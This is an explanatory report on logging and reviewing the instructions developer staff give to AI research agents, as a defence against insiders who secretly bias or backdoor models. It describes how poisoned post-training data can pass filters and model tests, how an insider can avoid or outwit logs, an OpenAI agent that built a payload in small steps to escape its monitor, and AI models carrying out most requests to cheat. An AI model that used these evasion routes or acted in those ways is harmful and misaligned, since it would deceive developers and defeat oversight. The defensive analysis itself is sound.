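# Logging and human review of the instructions staff give to AI research agents

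## Why the instructions given to research agents matter

AI research agents are systems that use tools to carry out research or engineering tasks over many steps, on a person's instruction. Companies that develop advanced AI models now use these agents to help build the next models. An instruction is any text a person uses to direct an agent, including prompts, task descriptions, standing configuration files and follow-up messages. A developer can keep these texts in an instruction log, which records who gave each instruction, when, to which agent and with what access. The developer can also have people read the log.

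One reason to log and review these instructions is the risk from insiders, meaning people with authorised access to the developer's systems, from a junior engineer to the chief executive. An insider who wanted to change a model's goals in secret used to need the help, or at least the inattention, of several colleagues. When agents do those colleagues' work, the insider may be able to act alone. Reading the insider's instructions might expose the plan, but it might also reveal nothing, because people can hide their aims in what they ask for.

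### What research agents do inside a developer

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a model answers long questions badly. The agent might read the training code, write a test, run it, draft new training examples, start a small training run on them and write up what happened. The engineer may step in at several of these points or only at the end. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, splits the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research, and agents now do part of both.

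Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives some of the most detailed public figures on how large that part is. The company graded its own research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while a person supervises, in the company's words as quoted in Boston 25 News's *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached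 AL5.

These figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how much of each task AI had done, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Outsiders have little other evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on this kind of automation as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary company releases.

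The limited outside evidence suggests that progress is fast but still relies on people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal Anthropic data and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the report, which makes it harder to check. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

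So people still direct the work, but for a growing part of it they do so through a prompt and some supervision. Anthropic found that its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, so a typical session probably contains a good deal of human text after the opening request. The 26% is an average over all the work Anthropic measured, so the share for tasks that shape a model's goals could be higher or lower.

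### Goal tampering and secret loyalty

Goal tampering, which means secretly changing what training leads a model to pursue, is a form of subversion. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, distinguish subversion, which makes the model itself advance the attacker's interests, from sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work.

Subversion comes in several degrees. A systematic political bias is fairly easy to find, because it shows up whenever an evaluator asks about a sensitive topic. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase or signs that it is working in a government codebase, and any test without the trigger gives a clean result. In the long run, Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalty, a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of one person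 or group. By their strict definition, a secretly loyal model would scheme for its beneficiary across many situations without needing a trigger. They think current models lack the situational awareness and agency to do this, but that models may acquire both in the near future.

A cruder loyalty requires much less of the model, which only has to favor one side on a few topics. Banerjee and Aarne attribute the difference mainly to the model's abilities rather than the method of attack. The same poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias could lead a more capable model to plan on the attacker's behalf.

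An engineer might want the next model to favour one executive's interests when it gives advice, and so ask an agent to improve how the model handles questions about company leadership.

### Who might attempt it

The insiders Banerjee and Aarne have in mind are employees who have been recruited by a foreign intelligence service, act from ideology, or hold a personal grievance. They rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt an attack, below nation-states, though the categories overlap when a state recruits staff. The threat of prosecution should deter some of these employees. That threat is less certain when no foreign government is involved because, to Banerjee and Aarne's knowledge, US computer-fraud law has not been tested against employees who subvert a model through legitimate access.

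Staff at every level of seniority pose a risk, but the risk differs. Executives may face unusual temptation if AI capabilities jump suddenly, and they can often override the controls that apply to everyone else. Junior researchers and engineers have direct access to training pipelines, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and their actions attract less notice than an executive's. In the past, an executive who could not write training code would have had to recruit an engineer who could, but that dependence seems to be weakening. Business Today reports that Anthropic found managers making twice as many code commits (saved changes to shared code) as before.

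Inside access matters most in post-training, the later stage at which a developer shapes a model's behaviour with smaller, mostly private datasets. An outsider can plant text on the public web and hope that it survives filtering and enters the much larger dataset used earlier, in pre-training. Poisoning private post-training data generally requires an insider, who can study the developer's filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet this data less rigorously than web text. The engineer's examples about company leadership would enter during post-training.

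### How agents remove potential witnesses

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task among several people so that none can complete it alone. Banks and accounting departments do this on purpose. At an AI developer much of the separation came about simply because building a model was too much work for one person. Without agents, the engineer's plan would have had to pass through roughly these hands:

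1. Data. Somebody writes or commissions examples of the model giving advice on leadership questions. Anyone who checks the batch could notice that the same executive always comes out well.
2. Training. An engineer adds the examples to the training mix, or adjusts the reward function (the code that scores a model's answers during training), and starts the run. If that is a different engineer, the natural question is what the new data is for.
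3. Evaluation. Testers compare the new model with its predecessor. They might find its advice odd, or wonder why someone has rewritten the test for this topic.
4. Release. A manager approves the version that goes to users, largely on the strength of what the testers wrote.

Most of these people would not think of themselves as guards, but they could ask awkward questions, so a tamperer had to deceive them, recruit them or hope they were too busy to ask.

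Now the engineer can have one agent draft the examples, another add them to the training mix, and a third build the test used to evaluate the result. An agent can also write the summary that the approving manager reads. The engineer needs no accomplice, and colleagues might see no part of the plan except the summary.

This argument rests on how the work is organised, and it has limits because formal controls remain in place when a developer starts using agents. Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorisation, in which more than one person must approve a change, for dataset edits, data filter updates and the deployment of a new model. They also suggest splitting the filtering work among separate teams so that no insider understands the whole pipeline, though they concede that this reduces productivity and concentrates knowledge in a few people. A developer that enforces such rules still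 has some people who see what is being changed. But an approver who sees only a tidy description of a thousand new examples knows less about them than the person who used to write them.

Like a suspicious colleague, an agent might also refuse a task or report it. That would help if the request were open about an improper purpose. But a request to improve answers about company leadership gives an agent little to object to, and the agent has not heard the office gossip that might make a human colleague suspicious.

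When agents carry out every stage of the research, the instruction may be the only place where a human states an aim. The code, dataset and trained model all follow from that aim, but none of them has to include a description of it.

### Why inspecting the data and the model is not enough

Examining the training data and the finished model is worthwhile, but at present an insider could plausibly get past both checks, so a developer still has reason to read what the engineer typed.

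An attacker may need very little bad data. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They then consider a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, which makes 100 trillion tokens in all. At an average of 1,150 tokens per document, 250 documents come to about 287,000 tokens. To get that much past a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker must supply a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data.

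The calculation assumes that the figure of 250 documents holds for a model several hundred times larger than any in the experiment. It also concerns simple backdoors, and Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether poisoned pre-training data could produce a sophisticated loyalty at all. However, an insider's odds are probably better than the calculation implies, since someone who adds examples directly to post-training data can tailor them to the filter in advance. Researchers have produced poisoned datasets that get past a filtering model even when it has a full description of the attack.

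Tests of the finished model have a different weakness. Evaluators who can only question a model see only the behaviour their questions provoke, and Banerjee and Aarne consider such tests unlikely to uncover backdoors or sophisticated loyalties. To catch the engineer, a tester would have to ask for advice on a matter in which that executive stood to gain, then ask the same thing about someone else for comparison. Analysis of a model's internal workings often finds backdoors that questioning misses, but it is expensive on large models, and an attacker can design the tampering to evade it.

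Developers can also compute a checksum, a short digital fingerprint, of the approved model to confirm that nobody has replaced it. In the example, every checksum matches because the biased data enters through the ordinary pipeline and the official training run uses it. A record of changes to the dataset would show when the data was added and from whose account, but not whether that person wanted accurate or biased answers about the leadership. If written evidence of that intent exists, the engineer's messages to the agents are a likely place to find it.

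### Three uses of a log

A developer could want an instruction log for deterrence, detection or reconstruction after the fact. A log can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

Detection means that a reader notices a suspicious instruction early enough to stop the model's release. It is the most demanding use because the reader must find the instruction among a mass of ordinary work and see something wrong in its wording. Researchers can measure detection fairly directly by giving reviewers a mix of harmful and innocent instructions and counting how many of each they flag.

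Reconstruction begins after someone has found a problem by other means. Suppose users notice, a year after release, that the model's advice favours one executive. Investigators could then search the log for every instruction that involved the leadership examples, and read the engineer's follow-up messages with a specific suspicion in mind. Banerjee and Aarne similarly argue for logging every modification to training data, so that investigators can trace the source of compromised data discovered later. For this use, the record must be complete and unaltered. It would still be useful if a reviewer had seen nothing odd in the request at the time, but the model would already have been giving the skewed advice for a year.

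Any deterrent effect depends on people knowing that the log exists and thinking that someone may read it. Deterrence could be worth having even if reviewers open very few entries. It is also the hardest of these effects to demonstrate, because when it succeeds there is no attempt to observe, and an insider who expects the log to be read may instead word their instructions more carefully.

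## What has to be recorded, and how the record is protected

An investigator who opens the instruction log a year after a release can see only what the developer decided to keep, and has to trust that nobody, including the people who run the log, has edited it since.

### What a reviewable record contains

The engineer's opening request, to improve answers about company leadership, looks harmless. The engineer could put the more telling directions somewhere else, and any place that the log leaves out is a place to write freely. A reviewable record therefore needs at least the following:

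- The prompt, in its original wording. A summary would probably lose the odd turn of phrase that might make a reader stop.
- Standing instructions and configuration files. Many agents read a file of general directions at the start of every session. The engineer can write a line there once and never repeat it. The log needs the version that the agent read that day, because the engineer can change the file afterwards.
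- Attached documents. If the prompt is "follow the attached brief", the brief is the instruction. A link to it is not enough, since the link leads to whatever the file contains later.
- Follow-up messages. After seeing a first batch of examples, the engineer might reply that the ones about the chief executive are good and the rest need to be more like them. That reply reveals more than the opening request.
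- Instructions that agents pass to other agents. An agent that divides a job among three others writes their prompts itself. Without those prompts, nothing connects the engineer to work by an agent that the engineer never addressed.
- The author's verified identity. A name typed into a field proves little, so the log should take the identity from a sign-in that is hard to borrow, such as one that requires a physical security key.
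- The agent's access. A vague request matters more when the agent can write to the post-training data than when it can only read public documentation.
- Links to the resulting artefacts, meaning whatever the agent's work leaves behind, such as code, a dataset, a reward function or a trained model.

A developer can access most of the text on this list. OpenAI runs a monitor over its internal coding agents, and according to IT Brief UK, the monitor has the full conversation history in standard deployments. That includes user and developer messages, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs.

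One of OpenAI's cases also shows why the standing instructions belong in the record. An agent tried to obscure suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong. OpenAI concluded that the wording of the developer prompt, a standing instruction, had encouraged this. Rewriting the prompt made similar incidents rarer but did not end them. A reviewer who saw only the user's request and the agent's actions would probably have blamed the agent alone.

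### From the instruction to the training run

Suppose the engineer's first agent saves its thousand examples in a file, and a second agent adds that file to the training data for the released model. To make the examples traceable, the logging software can number each session and attach that number to every file the session creates. The training system can then record which files went into each training run and which model the run produced.

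With all of those links in place, an investigator can trace the biased model back to the run, the mix, the file and finally the session, which contains the engineer's messages. If the link between the file and the session is missing, the investigator knows when the file appeared but not who asked for it. This could happen if the agents save their work under one shared account. If thirty people used that account for four hundred sessions that week, the investigator has to read all four hundred, looking for any mention of leadership. Several innocent colleagues may have asked for something similar, so the engineer can say that the file came from one of them.

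The missing link between an instruction and the examples it produced also makes review harder for someone who reads the instruction the day it is given. The quickest way to check a harmless-looking request is to open those examples, and a reviewer who cannot find them has to judge the request by its wording alone.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend records that would cover the later part of this trail. For synthetic data (training data that a model has written), they want developers to record which model generated each sample. For deployment, they want logs of who approved the release, what testing took place and how the model is meant to behave. With these records, an investigator could trace the released model back to the file and identify the model that wrote it. The investigator would still need the instruction log to find out who asked for the file.

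Storage is a serious obstacle for some of Banerjee and Aarne's proposals. Complete provenance for a model might require saving its weights, gradients and training data at every step of training, which they expect to create major bottlenecks. At two bytes per parameter, a single snapshot of the 5-trillion-parameter model in their earlier calculation would take about 10 terabytes. Instructions are mostly text, and even a long prompt takes only kilobytes, so a developer could keep them for years.

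### Making a later change visible

The engineer may later regret a message and try to change it, or ask a friend who administers the log to do so. A tamper-evident log lets people detect later deletions or alterations. It usually relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint.

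In a hash chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

In a toy version simple enough to check by hand, each entry's fingerprint is the last two digits of the number of letters in the entry plus three times the previous fingerprint. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint. The log holds three entries, and somebody later changes the second from "Always favour the chief executive" (29 letters) to "Always give balanced advice" (24 letters).

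| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft examples about company leadership (35 letters) | 3 × 0 + 35 = 35 | 35 |
| 2. Always favour the chief executive (29 letters) | 3 × 35 + 29 = 134, so 34 | 3 × 35 + 24 = 129, so 29 |
| 3. Add the examples to the training mix (30 letters) | 3 × 34 + 30 = 132, so 32 | 3 × 29 + 30 = 117, so 17 |

If the person changes the text but leaves the stored fingerprint at 34, anyone who repeats the sum gets 29 and sees the mismatch. If the person also changes the fingerprint to 29, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the stored 32 should now be 17. The person can make the chain consistent again by recomputing every fingerprint to the end of the log. Anyone checking the log can then catch the change only if the old final fingerprint, 32, was kept somewhere the person could not reach.

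The toy function is far too weak for real use, because any other 29-letter sentence would have passed. A real hash function fixes that weakness, but protecting the record still requires something outside the tamperer's control.

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, supplied that something with a changing secret key. They considered a machine that keeps a log, might fall into an attacker's hands, and is only sometimes in contact with a second, trusted machine. The two machines share a secret key at the start. For each entry, the logging machine does three things:

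1. It computes the chain fingerprint, as above.
2. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for that fingerprint. Only someone with the key can produce a valid code.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old key.

An attacker who seizes the machine after entry 500 has the key for entry 501 but cannot reverse the hash function to recover the key for entry 2. The attacker can therefore delete entry 2 but cannot forge a replacement. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can compute every later key, check every code and detect the gap.

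The scheme also encrypts each entry under a key that depends on the entry's type, so the trusted machine can let a reviewer read some types and not others. A reviewer who can read an entry still cannot alter it without being detected. These limits might make it easier for a developer whose prompts contain trade secrets to admit reviewers.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once attackers control the logging machine, they can make it write whatever they want from then on. Kelsey repeated the point in a mailing-list message that Travis H. (2006) quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote*: such logs only work if the logging machine is trustworthy at the time of writing. Entries made before an outside hacker breaks in are therefore safe, but an administrator who has run the machine since it was installed may have been able to write false entries from the beginning.

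When a reliable connection to a trusted machine is always available, Schneier and Kelsey advise simply sending every entry there immediately. Most work inside an AI developer happens on a network where that should be possible. Schneier and Kelsey's key scheme could still be useful on machines that a developer isolates for security. Anthropic plans to use isolated environments soon for some of the systems that run its models.

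### Hash trees, write-once storage and outside copies

A plain hash chain is slow to check because an auditor may have to work through many other entries to confirm that one belongs to the log. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, shortens the work. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates it with four records. The software hashes each record, hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the two pair fingerprints together to get a single top fingerprint. Changing any record changes the top fingerprint. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the log's operator supplies record 3, the fingerprint of record 4 and the joint fingerprint of records 1 and 2. The auditor can then recompute the top fingerprint without seeing the other three records.

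The larger the log, the more data a tree saves compared with a hash chain. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), tested a log of 80 million events. To prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes. The tree's proof is small because 27 doublings are enough to pass 80 million, so the tree has only 27 levels. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or about 150 million a day, so the computing load should not deter a developer.

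Their assumptions about who might cheat also suit this subject better than Schneier and Kelsey's. They treat the log's operator as untrusted from the start, and mention insiders with high-level access who can subvert the logging system. The operator must publish a signed top fingerprint as the log grows, and auditors can demand two kinds of proof. A membership proof shows that a particular entry is still in the log. An incremental proof shows that today's log contains every entry in last month's log, in the same order. An operator who secretly goes back to last month and starts a different history cannot produce an incremental proof.

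An operator could also try to show different auditors different histories. Auditors can catch this by comparing the fingerprints they received, or the operator can publish the fingerprints where everyone gets the same ones. All of this depends on somebody doing the checks. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will audit an entry can tamper with it undetected. They assume at least one auditor who cannot be corrupted.

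Detecting a deletion does not restore the entry, so a developer also needs copies, or storage that nobody can overwrite. Schneier and Kelsey list write-once discs and paper printouts, and cite the example of Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a hacker in the 1980s and attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend modern write-once drives, copies in separate locations and regular re-hashing. The same measures would work for instructions.

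Another organisation could also hold the log's top fingerprint, which takes up a few dozen bytes and reveals practically nothing about the contents, whereas a full copy would expose the developer's secrets. An outside auditor who received the fingerprint every hour could later check whether the log shown to investigators was the one that existed at the time. Who inside the company has the authority to read or delete entries is a separate question.

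### What never reaches the log

None of these methods can detect an instruction that was never logged. If the engineer in the toy example sends the second message through an unlogged route, the log has two entries and every fingerprint is correct. The methods also can't ensure that an entry is true. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user can insert garbage, and claim only that nobody can hide or change it later without being noticed.

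The best protection against omissions is probably to log requests at a point they all have to pass through, such as the servers that run the models, rather than on each employee's computer. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that in February 2026 the company listed a pilot of roughly this kind among its candidate security projects. All interaction with its models, including internal research and training, would go through APIs (controlled interfaces that accept requests from other software), and nobody would handle the raw weights. The company then chose two other projects. A developer could also compare the log with records that someone else keeps, such as how many requests the servers processed. If the log contained fewer requests, the developer would know that some were missing, though not what they said.

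Several gaps would remain even then.

The log does not record spoken conversations. The executive might tell the engineer over lunch what the new examples should achieve, and the engineer might then type a neutral request. The log would include the engineer's name but not the executive's. If a follow-up includes the phrase "as we discussed", an investigator can at least learn that there was a discussion, though not what anyone said.

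Shared accounts obscure who wrote each instruction. They are convenient for automated jobs that start agents overnight, when no one is there to sign in. For these jobs, the log needs to include the name of whoever set up or last changed the job. If ten people can edit a job under one login, the developer can't tell which of them changed it.

Some models run outside the logged system. OpenAI says its monitor misses less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly in bespoke or local setups, and IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI is working to close the gap. That could still be up to a thousand interactions in every million. Accidents may happen only rarely in those setups, but an insider can choose to work in them. An engineer could also download an openly available model, have it write the thousand examples on a home computer, and bring in the finished file. The company's log would then show only a routine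 request for an agent to add a file to the training mix. If the log keeps a copy of the file, an investigator would have the examples but not the instructions that produced them, which are on a computer the company does not own.

Records can also be lost because they are not kept long enough. If the developer deletes instructions after ninety days and users notice the bias after a year, the relevant messages will be gone. A developer may have good privacy or legal reasons to delete some records. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that nothing else was deleted, so a developer could delete routine entries early and keep those that involved training data.

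### The changes to Grok's system prompt

In one public case, an insider used a similar method on a deployed chatbot rather than a research agent. xAI's chatbot Grok works from a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to every conversation. In May 2025, Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies on X, often in answer to unrelated questions.

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, put the cause at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a review process for prompt changes, and acknowledged that it "was circumvented in this incident". It named nobody and did not explain how the person got around the review. The precise time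 suggests that xAI had some record of the change. Outsiders have only the company's word for the rest.

It was also the second such episode in a few months. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that described Musk and Donald Trump as spreading misinformation, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed that episode, too, on an employee's unapproved prompt change. Both times the behaviour was obvious enough for users to notice, but a slight bias towards one executive might have lasted much longer.

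xAI promised three things after the May incident: extra checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The third created something like an outside copy. GitHub repositories use chained fingerprints much like those described above, and anyone can download the history.

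Two months later the public history turned out to be incomplete. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI traced this to an update that had brought deprecated instructions back into use for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One of the lines xAI blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was absent from the history of published prompts. He urged xAI, which was updating the repository by hand, to publish each prompt automatically on deployment. The repository's fingerprints could all have been valid despite the missing text, because they cover only what someone adds to the repository.

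When xAI did record its changes, outsiders could follow them. Later in July, Willison traced the company's repairs line by line, down to three words added to the end of one instruction. Such openness was unusual. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) rated OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having no transparency about the system prompts of their frontier systems. Anthropic published prompts for its Claude apps along with a log of changes, though Willison had found that they left out the descriptions of the model's tools. Publishing these product prompts reveals nothing about what staff tell agents inside the company.

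### What developers say they record

The most concrete public description of internal coverage is of OpenAI's monitoring. eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* reports that Google DeepMind analysed a million internal coding-agent tasks, so it must also keep records on a large scale. Both efforts mainly concern misbehaviour by the agents, as did the pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A log built to watch agents will usually also contain the human's messages, but it may lack a verified author or a link to the resulting dataset, because the developer did not need them to monitor the agents.

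Anthropic has publicly committed to a goal that does cover people. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals, includes moving toward an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development by January 1, 2027. The company aims to keep comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities, and to use AI to analyse those records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by human or AI insiders. One of its stated reasons is to make sure that insiders have not manipulated the training of its models. When Anthropic updated the roadmap on October 19, 2026, it kept the goal and the date but reported no specific progress. It does not define "critical" activities, and a request to improve answers about company leadership might not be recognised as one.

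The same update describes a related project, already running, in which Anthropic signs all of its internal token traffic. A digital signature is a code, made with a secret key, that stops matching if anyone alters what it covers. Anthropic uses the signatures to check that outputs come from a specific set of model weights, so that an attacker cannot secretly substitute another model. The signing has caught one integrity glitch, which Anthropic calls extremely rare and benign. That is some evidence that the check works on an accidental fault. Nobody has yet published a test of it against an insider trying to get past it, and, like a checksum, it would not stop the engineer in any case.

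Anthropic has been less specific about how long it keeps records, and it gives no retention period for its employees' instructions. The roadmap once included a goal on data retention, mainly about customers whose data the company promises not to store. Anthropic completed an internal report on retention in March 2026, then decided in May not to set another dated goal, saying it had begun a major project to improve retention for certain future models.

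The company has also stopped routinely checking a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a recent repeat also flagged nothing. There may well have been nothing to find, but a sample could include only a handful of the engineer's thousand examples, and each might look reasonable on its own.

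Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap, in part to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. All of its full-time employees can read the unredacted version.

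## How much a single instruction reveals about intent

Suppose a reviewer opens one entry in a complete, unaltered log and sees that an engineer asked an agent to work on the model's answers about company leadership. How much the reviewer can learn about the engineer's aim depends heavily on how openly the engineer chose to write.

### Four grades of openness

An engineer who wants the next model to favour the chief executive could put the request in roughly four ways, from most to least revealing:

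1. The aim stated openly: "Write examples that teach the model to take the chief executive's side, and keep this quiet." Almost any reader would stop here.
2. The aim in euphemism: "Let's make sure the model appreciates what the chief executive brings to the company." A reader may sense a hint, but the engineer can deny it.
3. A vague goal: "Get the leadership answers to a place the executive team will be happy with." The engineer names a result and leaves the agent to work out how to reach it.
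4. A request identical to honest work: "Improve how the model handles questions about company leadership." An honest colleague might have typed the same words last week.

People use euphemism with AI systems. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant in an experiment who earned more when an AI reported higher numbers. The participant told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

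Honest people often give agents vague goals, so vagueness alone is little reason for suspicion. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real exchanges between programmers and coding agents. In 56% of them, the opening instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. *RealSWE* (2026) analysed 718 opening requests from the same collection and found that the typical one was a casual, confident order, not written in the first person. The law also allows for incomplete instructions when one person acts for another. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a human agent has "implied authority" to do what they reasonably understand the task to require.

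### Weighing one instruction

The likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a text points to a malicious author. It is the probability that a malicious author would write the text, divided by the probability that an honest author would:

likelihood ratio = P(text | malicious author) / P(text | honest author)

If the ratio is 1, the text is no evidence either way. The reviewer starts from the prior odds, which are the odds that the author is malicious before anyone reads the text, and multiplies:

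posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, which is the share of all instructions that are malicious. Nobody knows that share. The following table uses invented numbers, including prior odds of 1 to 10,000, and covers only instructions about the leadership answers. The second and third columns show the share of each group's instructions that falls into each grade.

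| Grade | Malicious authors | Honest authors | Likelihood ratio | Odds after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated openly | 2% | 0.00001% | 200,000 | 20 to 1 |
| Euphemism | 8% | 0.04% | 200 | 1 to 50 |
| Vague goal | 30% | 12% | 2.5 | 1 to 4,000 |
| Identical to honest work | 60% | 30% | 2 | 1 to 5,000 |

The remaining honest instructions are specific requests, such as correcting an executive's job title.

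An open statement raises a very low probability to about 95%. The ordinary request doubles the odds, which remain tiny. It raises them only because, in this example, insiders choose bland wording more often than their colleagues do. If both groups used it equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the reviewer would learn nothing from the request.

A high ratio is of little use if malicious authors seldom write that kind of text. In the table, 90% of their instructions are in the bottom two rows, where reading the instruction barely changes the odds of malicious intent. A reviewer who acted only on open statements would usually be right, but would miss 98 of every 100 malicious instructions.

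The honest column also depends on the author's job. Developers employ red teams to attack their own models and find weaknesses. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, warns that an insider could have an agent research hidden loyalties and claim that the work was red-teaming. If 1% of a red team's honest instructions resemble the open statement, the statement's ratio for an author on that team falls from 200,000 to 2, the same as the bland request's. Banerjee recommends that only specific employees do this research and that the developer log and review it. Once AI systems can automate a significant part of AI research, he also recommends monitoring researchers' commands to them.

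A developer could estimate the honest column by sampling its own log, since nearly all the instructions in it are presumably honest. The malicious column is much harder to estimate because there seems to be no public collection of instructions from real tamperers, and staff who pose as tamperers in an exercise may write differently from someone whose job is at risk.

### What people ask for when they need not spell it out

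Some of the closest evidence comes from experiments that gave people a reason to cheat and an AI system that could do it for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments across four main studies. In the first three studies, participants saw ten die rolls and earned from 1 cent for each reported 1 up to 6 cents for each reported 6, so they could earn more by exaggerating.

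In the first study, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program. The researchers assigned each person who delegated to one of three methods:

- Explicit rules. The participant wrote down which number to report for each of the six possible rolls. To cheat, they had to write out the lie.
- Examples. The participant chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program. One set was honest, one sometimes exaggerated, and one always reported a six.
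- A high-level goal. The participant set a seven-notch dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of the people who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who delegated using explicit rules, 50% using examples and 15% using the dial. In the second study, with 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, whichever method they were given, and they were about as honest as those who delegated in the first study.

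The 15% figure partly reflects how the researchers counted. They classed only the "maximize accuracy" notch as honest, so someone who set the dial at random would have had a one-in-seven chance (about 14%) of being classed as honest. The main findings still held when they analysed the size of the reported rolls instead.

The pattern is discouraging for log reviewers. People who delegated cheated least when they had to write out the request to cheat, which is also when a reviewer could most easily have spotted it.

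People mostly direct research agents in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions were milder. In the third study, 390 people wrote short instructions for a human agent and for an AI agent. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. People asked for no more cheating from the AI than from the human.

The researchers also checked whether readers could recognise what the writers wanted. They recruited 98 people to classify the instructions, and these raters judged about 40% of them to be requests for cheating. This was higher than the writers' own figure, and the whole difference came from partial cheating, which the raters saw in 25% of instructions and the writers acknowledged in 10%. GPT-4 classified the same instructions and put the total at 26%, close to the writers' figure, but this does not prove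 that it picked out the right instructions.

These totals limit how much a rater's verdict could reveal about intent. Suppose the writers told the truth, so 25 of every 100 instructions asked for cheating. Even if the raters caught all 25, they also flagged 15 of the 75 honest ones, or a fifth. A dishonest instruction was then at most five times as likely as an honest one to be flagged. If the odds that an instruction was dishonest were 1 to 10,000 beforehand, a flag would raise them to at most 1 to 2,000. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that the writers may have understated their dishonesty, in which case the raters did better than this.

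Another 975 people then acted as the human agents, with a bonus for reporting what the writer wanted. In the fourth study, the researchers replaced the dice with a tax task. The 695 people in the final sample earned money by sorting numbers, then told an agent how much of it to declare for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Another 869 people served as agents. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. Four AI models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

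An explicit ban at the end of the writer's instruction reduced the models' obedience more than any other warning the researchers tried. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) were released in 2023 or 2024, so current ones may behave differently. Still, the gap supports the earlier concern about losing witnesses, because a colleague who refuses a dishonest request at least knows that someone made it.

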